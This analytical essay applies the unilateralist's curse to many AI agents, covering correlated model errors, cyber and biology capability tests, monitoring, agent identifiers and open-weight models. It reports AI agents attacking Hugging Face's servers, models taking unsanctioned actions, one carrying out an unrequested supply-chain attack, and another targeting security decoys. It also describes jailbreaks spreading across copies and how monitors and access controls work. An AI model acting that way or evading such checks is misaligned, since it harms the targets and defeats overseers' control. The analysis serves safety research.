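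With enough actors, the risk of a mistake can be substantial even when the case against acting is much clearer. If the true value is −3, one actor misjudges it about once in 740 times, but at least one of a thousand actors does so 74 per cent of the time. At −5, a single actor errs about once in 3.5 million times, yet the chance that at least one of a million actors errs is still 25 per cent.

The individual estimates in this model are unbiased, since each actor is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Harm arises because only the highest estimate matters. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse. Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 may be a real example. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm. Many other landowners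 could have released rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that the probability of a mistake approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the act is so bad that even the largest error would not make it look good. In that case, no agent performs it. For an AI agent, a fixed rule against a certain kind of act would work like such a maximum, provided the agent obeys the rule however good the act looks.

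### The principle of conformity

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a *principle of conformity*. When any one of several people could act alone, a person who acts for the common good should become less willing to act, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They describe three ways to follow this principle.

One way to resolve the disagreement is to share evidence and talk, but this often fails. People may not know who else is in the same position, they may still disagree after hearing everything, and discussing whether to reveal a secret may give it away.

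Each actor can also correct its own estimate, as a sensible bidder does by bidding less than the item seems to be worth. An actor's decision makes a difference only if everybody else has held back, so it should estimate the act's value on the assumption that all the others judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how favourable an estimate should be before anyone acts on it, assuming that values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution. A lone actor should act on any estimate above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. In the example with a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. Little is lost if the true value is +1, because at least one of the four still acts 94 per cent of the time.

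The remaining option is for each actor to keep its own opinion but let somebody else decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person in the group choose, brings the risk with five actors back down from 58 to 16 per cent. A majority vote lowers it to 3 per cent, since three of the five would have to make the same mistake. The group can also defer to laws and customs, or set up a new procedure, as American microbiologists did when they paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974 until they could agree on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference the next year. If the actors can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result.

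For an AI agent, the obvious rule of this kind is to ask a person before any irreversible step. This helps only partly if a thousand agents ask a thousand different operators, because the most optimistic operator then decides whether the step is taken. Bostrom and colleagues notice the same difficulty with national laws. If every scientist defers to her government, the project goes ahead in the country whose government views it most favorably.

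### Are rational actors cursed, and is the curse bad?

The model assumes that actors naively follow their own estimates. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that actors who share the same goals and think clearly would not do this. Suppose fifteen scientists each have an impression of whether publishing a paper would do good. Each impression is right 75 per cent of the time, and good and bad were equally likely beforehand. A scientist with a favourable impression realizes that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are following their impressions, their silence means that all fourteen think the paper harmful, so she should stay silent too. But if they all reason like this, she can no longer infer what the others think from their silence, and she should trust her own impression again.

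Agents can reduce the risk of a harmful action by acting at random with the right probability. In the essay's model, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish about 15 per cent of the time. The group of fifteen then publishes a harmful paper 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone follows their impressions, and withholds a good one 18 per cent of the time. As more scientists are added, the risk of publishing a harmful paper settles at about 42 per cent instead of approaching certainty. This is still a poor result, since a majority vote among the original fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

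Bostrom and colleagues accept that sufficiently rational actors can manage the unilateralist's curse, but doubt that people can do the necessary calculation in practice. A developer could in principle train the right degree of caution into every copy of a model. The developer would need to estimate how many other actors face the same choice, and the copies would have to act differently from one another although they reason alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), an experiment with coordination games, gives some reason to doubt that copies could diverge in this way. Language models were much better than people at settling on the same choice, but much worse at making different choices when that was the aim.

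Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). He accepts the paper's reasoning but thinks it is often unnecessary because society's institutions already deal with most of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug on a computer should pass it on even if she suspects side effects, because later stages of testing exist to find them. Markets likewise rely on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong finds the curse most serious where such protection is missing, as with rare but extreme disasters, badly regulated fields, and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. A Type-1 vulnerability would also fit his exceptions, since nobody can withdraw a pathogen after the first trial.

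People who defied the majority have also done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false, along with Ignaz Semmelweis, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. The essay argues that fear, loyalty and the threat of punishment already hold people back, and that people who urge caution should cite specific harms instead of a general rule. It accepts that weapons technology calls for particular care, but describes altruists as at most a minor source of danger there.

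Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They write that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have made things better, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, whose colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. The 2013 version adds Galileo and calls the implication embarrassing. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, that the vote could include people outside the group, such as the American public in Ellsberg's case, and that if people in the past deferred too much to authority, the curse may have helped offset this. A reader commented on the essay that Galileo and the Church disagreed about what was good, as did Ellsberg and the officials around him, so neither case involved well-meaning people who merely estimated differently.

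The 2013 version also considers luck. A long run of good outcomes would normally be strong evidence in favour of bold individuals, but the outcomes may have been correlated. Generations of inventors may in effect have made one large bet on science, which happened to succeed. Correlation matters even more for AI agents, because one person who defies the majority acts alone, whereas every copy of a widely used model may act on the same unusual judgement.

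### Five copies with one error

If the five actors in the worked example are copies of one model and make exactly the same error, either all of them act or none does. The chance that at least one acts is then 16 per cent, the same as for a single actor. If the errors of every pair of actors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one acts is 41 per cent.

Shared errors also make majority voting, the best remedy, ineffective. A majority vote among five independent actors reduces the risk to 3 per cent, but five identical copies always vote the same way, so the risk stays at 16 per cent. Consulting four more copies would therefore make a decision look safer without reducing the risk.

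Catastrophe might require a larger number of attempts, and in that case the same change can either raise or lower the risk. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 per cent chance of making a harmful attempt in some period. The expected number of attempts is one, however the agents are related. The table shows the chance of at least one attempt, at least 100 and at least 500 for different groupings of the agents. Agents within a group always do the same thing, and the groups are independent.

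| How the 1,000 agents are related | At least 1 attempt | At least 100 | At least 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten groups of 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | Practically zero |
| Three groups of about 333 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3 in a million |
| All identical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a single pathogen release is enough to cause devastation, as in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom", agents that share the same errors are much safer than independent ones, because a thousand identical agents are 630 times less likely to produce an attempt. If devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, as it would with bombs, independent agents are practically harmless at this rate, and only agents that fail together are a threat.

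Agents split into several groups, each with its own shared errors, can be more dangerous than agents that all share the same errors. If an attack needs 100 participants, ten groups of 100 are ten times as dangerous as one group of 1,000, because each group is large enough on its own and there are ten chances for one to go wrong. A market with a moderate number of popular models could therefore be more dangerous than a monopoly for some weapons, but safer for those that need 500 attackers.

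The table counts attempts, but copies of a model also share its weaknesses. If the model is consistently wrong about one necessary step, all 1,000 attempts fail at that step. Copies may also choose the same target, in which case 100 attacks may do little more damage than one.

### What the copies share and what they do not

Copies of one model can fail together because they have the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds to a given input. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the failure correlation of agents on a shared base model "near one", and concludes that a bank should add up their risks in full instead of assuming that some will cancel out. This is prudent for a bank, but the correlation is probably lower in practice.

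In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, copies of Mythos 5 behaved differently even on closely related tasks. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, whereas perfectly correlated copies would have done so in all of them or none. The results varied because the runs covered two different simulated networks and the model's output is partly random.

Agents differ mostly in what surrounds the model. One may have access to a laboratory's ordering system and another only to a calendar, and they work from different documents and memories of past jobs. Operators also set them up differently. Under Anthropic's guidelines for its model Claude, for example, an operator can give the model instructions, information and a persona, and can widen or narrow its default behaviour within limits that Anthropic sets. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which changes its weights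 through further training on the customers' own examples.

How much these differences help depends on what the 0.1 per cent chance represents. It might mean that the model has a known flaw which one job in a thousand triggers. Agents doing unrelated jobs are then practically independent, even though their weights are identical, and the chance of at least one attempt is 63 per cent. Or it might mean that there is a one in a thousand chance that the model has a flaw which every job triggers, in which case the agents are completely correlated.

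Intermediate cases are more plausible. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that one job in a hundred triggers. Each agent's chance of an attempt is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one attempt among the thousand is 10 per cent, and the chance of a hundred or more is negligible. Each agent's chance is the same if there is instead a 0.5 per cent chance of a flaw that one job in five triggers, but then the chance of at least one attempt and the chance of at least a hundred are both 0.5 per cent. Testers cannot distinguish these cases from an average rate of misbehaviour alone. They would also have to find out which situations cause the misbehaviour and how common those situations are.

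#### Jailbreaks, shared parts and messages

Many agents can face the same situation at once. Text that defeats the safeguards of one copy of an agent will probably defeat those of other copies that receive it in similar contexts, so an attacker who finds one jailbreak can use it thousands of times. One person can then carry out an attack that would otherwise take hundreds of people, without any increase in the number of actors. This is dangerous where causing serious harm requires hundreds of attacks.

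Besides the model, agents may share prompt templates, tool definitions, and the document collections they search, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. A change to any of these can spread to every agent that relies on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that many important services depend on a few cloud and model companies, so one failure could affect all of those services.

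Communication is a separate cause of joint failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes the weaknesses agents share because they run on the same model from the conformity that develops when they influence one another. Shared weights make a large number of attempts more likely, but they also make it more likely that there will be none. Communication can make a large number more likely without reducing the chance of at least one. Suppose that the 1,000 agents begin independently, and that each one that makes an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of drawing in a hundred others. The chance of at least one attempt is still 63 per cent, while the chance of a hundred rises from practically zero to 39 per cent. The attack on Hugging Face, which agents joined through their message board, was closer to this case than to one in which copies each had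 the same idea.

Anthropic's guidelines describe Claude directing copies of itself as subagents, which treat the directing copy as their operator or user. A mistaken plan by the directing copy can therefore become every subagent's instructions. The directing copy is supposed to treat the subagents' reports only as information, so the guidelines do not give the subagents the same authority over it.

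### How far different models share errors

Using models from different companies, instead of copies of one model, reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models, when two models were both wrong they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

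Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

In the same paper, Kim and colleagues tested directly how likely it is that at least one of many actors departs from the rest. They simulated a labour market of up to twenty firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, an applicant would have a 0.3 per cent chance of getting no interview from any of the twenty. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of twenty, about 20 per cent of applicants got none. The models often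 rejected the same people, so applicants had far fewer than twenty separate chances. Part of this agreement is reasonable, because any competent judge would turn down people who are badly suited to a job.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. The models therefore shared enough mistakes to undermine a vote, but they still differed from one another. Those differences are the greater worry when a vulnerability needs only one actor, because a single agent that departs from the rest could be enough.

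Agreement on wrong answers overstates how closely two models are related, because some wrong answers are common across models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), by Tieman and Markou, corrects for this. They had 38 models answer the questions in ten benchmarks five times each. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two models would make the same mistake by chance. On a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means the maximum possible, shared failure was modest, averaging roughly 0.14.

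Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to choose models that fail separately. They collected answers to open-ended questions and used a file-compression program to measure how similar two models' texts were. Shared failure on the benchmarks fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Comparing the meaning of the answers instead made hardly any difference. The correction removes whatever all 38 models have in common, so a weakness that every language model shares would not show up as an excess in any pair. This is a drawback here because such a weakness could make agents from different companies fail together.

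All these measurements concern answers to questions. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), by Ross, So and colleagues, comes closer to action. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 market situations, and set aside the part of each decision that simply responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If the remaining parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the average over N models has variance

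(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding more models shrinks the left-hand term but not the right-hand term, which therefore sets a floor on the variance. Ross and colleagues put this floor at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. An unlimited number of such models would therefore cancel out one another's errors only about as well as two independent models. Pairs of more capable models had more similar errors, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The sample is small, since all 21 pairs come from the same seven models.

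Copies of a single model then traded in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the true value as more agents took part. In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. In a market made up entirely of agents, pricing errors were then five to seven times as large as in the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always traded in the right direction without the false comments, but did so only 42 per cent of the time with them. This shows how otherwise harmless similarity can make agents fail together when they share a source of information. However, the comments were close to instructions, and an agent that distrusted them would have done better.

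People also share errors, so agents should be compared with people. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* found that when nothing was at stake in agreeing or disagreeing, language models' choices were considerably more alike than people's. A million agents should therefore count as fewer independent actors than a million people. None of these experiments shows how large this difference is for catastrophic acts, because they measure frequent mistakes, whereas an attempt at mass killing would be extremely rare. Models that often choose the same wrong answer in an exam might still have quite different rare flaws.

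### Correcting a shared flaw

If a developer keeps a model on servers that it or its partners control, it can also repair a shared flaw in all the copies at once. The developer can add a filter, replace the model or switch it off, and the change affects every agent that runs on the model.

A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer ensure that a flaw is corrected in every copy. Anyone may have copied the files, and each operator decides whether to install a corrected version. Some never hear about the flaw, and a few may prefer the model as it was. The flaw can therefore last as long as people use the released weights, and people who fine-tune the model may pass it on to their own versions.

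Even for a hosted model, somebody has to notice the flaw in time. If one job in a thousand triggers it, the first incidents will probably be scattered and can serve as a warning. That warning may be enough where devastation needs hundreds of attacks. If a news event, a date or a message between agents triggers the flaw in every copy on the same afternoon, people have much less time to react.

A developer that can update every copy of a model can also create shared errors, because a careless update can put a new flaw into all of them overnight. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends that firms keep a record of each version of the model, prompts, tools and documents their agents share, and have someone independent review every change. A developer can also try an update on a small share of agents first. This danger is smaller for models with released weights, because no single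 update reaches everyone and the versions in use become more different over time. Hundreds of agents are then less likely to fail on the same day, but there are more separate versions in which a dangerous flaw could survive.

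## What an agent would need to cause a catastrophe, and what could stop it

The fifth premise is that some agents could succeed in a harmful attempt despite the people and systems in their way. To do so, an agent would need the knowledge to plan the act, access to the right computer systems or materials, a way to do the physical work, and enough time to finish before anyone noticed.

An attempt fails if any of these is missing, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent making an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of knowing enough, a 2 per cent chance of then getting access, a 1 per cent chance of completing the physical work, and a 10 per cent chance of staying unnoticed throughout. One attempt in 100,000 then succeeds, which is the rate assumed in the earlier example of ten billion runs a year. Perfect knowledge would only double that rate, while machines that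 raised the chance of completing the physical work from 1 to 50 per cent would multiply it by fifty. A high score on a test of knowledge is therefore weak evidence of danger while the other chances stay low.

An agent's access depends less on its abilities than on what people give it. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's capabilities from its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its *permissions*, the authority to use them. An agent may know how to transfer money but have no bank account, or have an account it is only permitted to view. Stix and colleagues advise operators to check whether a task requires each affordance, then grant only the permissions the agent needs.

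### Attacks on computer networks

Agents have progressed furthest in hacking. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half of them by the time of the report. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

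Those tasks each test a single skill, whereas a real attack combines many. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all the steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six could be due to chance. But the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation built around industrial control systems that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts.

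These tests measure knowledge and the ability to act on it. AISI gave the models access by starting them inside the network, and told them to attack. The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has network access.

Detection could make a large difference. If each of 32 steps carried an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, an agent that performed every step perfectly would finish unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. With a 1 per cent chance per step, it would finish unnoticed 72 per cent of the time. Real defenders vary a good deal in how well they detect intruders. OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's servers for about two days before Hugging Face locked them out.

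OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to measuring attacks on well-defended targets. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the level above "High" in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In a separate test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two more that were previously unknown.

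This is the company's own assessment, and the published results on disclosed flaws come from a version of the model with fewer restrictions than the public one. OpenAI also doesn't mention any security staff trying to stop the model while it worked. Still, these results make it hard to argue that agents lack the knowledge for serious cyberattacks.

It is less clear whether a cyberattack could devastate civilization. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, but to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation, agents would probably have to disable power, water and food distribution in many countries and keep them disabled while engineers worked to restore them. That makes a cyberattack more like "moderately easy nukes", where many attacks have to succeed, than like the pathogen in "moderately easy bio-doom". The comparison with bombs may be too reassuring, though, because thousands of organizations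 run the same software, and a single unknown flaw could let agents into all of them on the same day.

### Biological harm

With a contagious pathogen, one success might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but the agent faces more obstacles. Knowledge is no longer the main obstacle. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), all the agents tested outperformed the median human expert on three kinds of computer-based biology task, including one that tested whether they could get past the screening of DNA orders. They did worse on tasks that required new reasoning than on tasks with published protocols.

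Materials are harder to obtain. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against databases of sequences of concern, as *BioFirewall* (2026) describes, and researchers are working on methods that would judge a sequence by what it does instead of by its resemblance to a known danger. Bostrom proposed in 2019 that a few closely monitored providers should make DNA as a service, so that not everybody could buy a machine to make it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) raises a similar concern that screening agents' requests at large automated laboratories may not be enough if small machines elsewhere will accept the same requests. The paper suggests building the small machines to run only jobs that carry a certified digital signature.

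The physical work has been the largest obstacle. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, finds that hands-on work and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down, remain substantial barriers. Robots lower these barriers for some kinds of work. In *ABC-Bench*, an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then correctly assembled pieces of DNA in three experiments. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software that lets agents check planned experiments in simulation, recover when equipment stops halfway, and design further tests to find what is distorting a result. This research is benign and has yet to show that such gains lead to significant biological discoveries. But it makes laboratory work less dependent on people,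 and that dependence has so far protected against both misaligned agents and unskilled terrorists.

An agent would also need much more time than most agents get. A biological project takes weeks or months, during which suppliers, colleagues or laboratory staff might notice something odd. But checking each step separately may not be enough. *BioFirewall* points out that risk builds up over a sequence of steps and that an agent may use a permission long after receiving it.

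### The trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps people with the physical work is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

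Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others), and they tended to get further through each procedure even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do the work by hand.

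The trial is evidence against a large effect from AI, but it is fairly uninformative about a moderate one. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of people with it would complete the sequence. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, although OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 became available before it ended.

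Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure what an agent could arrange by itself. The participants had to know what to ask, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. An agent would not depend on a novice's questions. It could also give work to automated equipment or trained staff, whereas the trial blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help and did not test tools that automate laboratory work. In these respects the result probably understates what an agent could do.

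In other respects, the trial overstates how easily an agent could succeed. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, the materials and permission to use them, so the trial did not test whether anyone could acquire them. They also divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An agent would have to obtain all this and connect the steps while hiding its purpose from anyone who would object. The trial most closely resembles a case in which an agent sends written instructions to unskilled helpers in a laboratory that somebody else has equipped. Its low success rates are reassuring for that case, at least for the models of 2025.

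The fifth premise is therefore much better supported for cyberattacks than for pathogens. Agents have shown they can carry out long attacks on networks, but such attacks would probably have to succeed many times to devastate civilization. A single pathogen might be enough, but no experiment described here had an agent obtain the materials, do the physical work and avoid detection by itself.

### Changing what agents are disposed to do

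Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. He considers changing motives unpromising for Type-1 vulnerabilities, since a single willing person may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Agents look more promising, because developers already shape their dispositions through training. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set up decoy targets around the hardest tasks from the benchmark involved, to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

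OpenAI had designed that test around a failure it already knew about. In AISI's simulation, also in September, a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack it had not been asked to carry out in 29 per cent of runs. The two results may be consistent, because the versions and tasks differed, but good behaviour in one kind of situation may not carry over to another. Finding no failures in a test also does not show that the failure rate is zero.

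Retraining can still help a great deal where successes are already rare. In the earlier example, agents added 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, or one every hundred years. If retraining made harmful attempts a hundred times rarer, the average wait would rise to ten thousand years, though it would shorten as companies ran more agents and the agents became more capable.

Stix and colleagues doubt that training could ever remove the problem. They describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction, and they think malfunctions would occasionally occur even in perfectly aligned systems, which is why the permissions of a well-behaved agent still matter. They therefore consider it highly likely that society will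 face such a threat at some point, and recommend holding the vulnerability in check indefinitely through monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

Deterrence fails against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but legal liability might work better on developers and operators, who have money and reputations to lose.

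### Watching agents instead of people

Bostrom illustrates effective policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to a computer system. AI programs flag suspicious activity to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He acknowledges that it could help protect despots from rebellion, and that people who feel watched may become guarded and conventional.

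Watching agents requires no such equipment. When a company hosts a model, everything that agents running on it read and produce already passes through the company's computers. Chan and colleagues propose three ways to use this access.

An *agent identifier* marks an action as an agent's and may show which agent took it. When an agent sends a request to a bank, for example, the identifier could be a short label attached to the request. The label could link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, its test results, its permissions and the people responsible for it. The bank could then refuse agents that lack certain guarantees, and a regulator investigating a fraud could ask the host to shut down the agent involved.

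*Real-time monitoring* checks an agent's behaviour as it happens and can stop the agent. Chan and colleagues think it is suited to enforcing clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools, and to spotting warning signs, such as an agent starting many sub-agents or using a lot of computing power. The host could pause such an agent until its user confirmed the request, as a bank suspends an account with unusual activity. Monitoring many agents together might also expose a plan in which no single agent does anything alarming.

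*Activity logs* record what an agent did so that investigators can reconstruct it later. The host may need to keep these logs long after the agent has stopped, because the harm may appear late or another agent may have continued the work.

Identifiers mainly restrict an agent's access, while monitoring reduces how long it can act before somebody notices. Logs would come too late to prevent a disaster that takes only one successful attempt, but developers can use logs of near-misses to learn what to correct before a worse attempt.

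OpenAI already monitors Astra in its commercial products. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop work that may be unauthorized. A user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get the chance to review the action, but a program that accesses the model directly stops without that option. OpenAI expects some false alarms, especially when an agent works for a long time, and writes that monitoring cannot replace good alignment.

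Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards its products had in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, the company already had the necessary safeguards but left them out of the experiment in which its agents were most dangerous. In August it paused some training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring there too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as better monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training.

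A blunter remedy is for the host to cut off an agent's computing power. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for large deployments that customers run themselves and ask those customers for proof of similar safeguards. Banks, laboratories and other companies whose services agents need could also require identifiers. An agent might get around this by using a website as a person would, so Chan and colleagues suggest asking for proof of human identity before especially risky actions. They would prioritize services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals.

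These measures are less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, but the advantage shrinks as people delegate more of their lives to agents. Monitoring an agent that handles a person's letters, money and medical appointments is in effect monitoring the person. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to spy on than people, because everything that many users' agents do passes through one company, and governments could abuse that access. They recommend collecting no more data than the risk of the activity justifies, and call for more research before anyone makes their measures compulsory. Strict monitoring is therefore easiest to justify in a few dangerous kinds of work, where people already accept checks on human staff.

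### Models that anyone can download

None of these measures works reliably on a model whose weights are public, because a user can run it on a private computer, keep no logs, and undo the developer's safeguards and training.

Open models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI similarly estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

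If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open model would match it between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step forward. It also warns against applying the figures to fields other than hacking. An open model with as much knowledge of biology as a closed one would still face the same physical obstacles.

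Open models are also cheap to run. At advertised prices, one full run of the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. A cloud company might notice a customer who runs a million agents, but it is unlikely to notice one who spends a few dollars. Controlling computing power could therefore help if devastation requires hundreds of attacks, but it would help much less if one agent is enough.

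Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development as unrealistic and ruinous, but favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Developers could follow this principle by delaying the release of a model's weights until defenders had used an equally capable closed model to find and fix weaknesses. AISI values the gap between open and closed models for this reason. But open models also have benefits, including privacy, independence from a few large companies, and some safety research that requires access to the weights.

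A delay also has to apply in every country. In Bostrom's example of a pathogen that could kill billions, a single state that fails to police its citizens endangers all the others. A state that lets a developer publish a sufficiently dangerous model would also endanger the others, and the files could reach every country within hours. Policing agents effectively may therefore require the global governance that Bostrom considers necessary for some vulnerabilities and that states have found hard to achieve.

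### Defenders with agents of their own

One reply is that defenders can use agents too. If attackers can run a million hacking agents, so can the people who protect banks and power stations, and most people with the money and computers to run that many would rather protect such places than destroy them.

There is some evidence for this in computer security. In a two-week exercise, AISI's staff used several leading models to search a test version of their own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. OpenAI plans to give selected defenders access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities while withholding them from the public. Defenders also have some natural advantages. They can inspect their own systems from the inside, and when a software company repairs a flaw, the repair protects every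 customer who installs it. But organizations that are slow to install it stay exposed, and attackers can use agents to find them.

How effective a defence must be depends on how many attacks must succeed to cause a catastrophe. Suppose agents make 1,000 independent attempts a year, each of which would succeed if nobody stopped it.

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least 100 successes |
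|---|---|---|
| 90% | Practically certain | About half |
| 95% | Practically certain | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 63% | Practically zero |
| 99.99% | 10% | Practically zero |
| 99.999% | 1% | Practically zero |

A defence that stops 95 per cent of attempts is excellent if devastation takes a hundred successful attacks, but useless if it takes only one. When it takes a hundred, defenders can learn from the attacks that get through and improve, and if attackers double their efforts, defenders can reasonably hope to keep pace by doubling theirs. When one is enough and there are 1,000 attempts a year, keeping the yearly risk at 1 per cent means missing only one attempt in 100,000. If the number of attempts rose tenfold, defenders could miss only one in a million.

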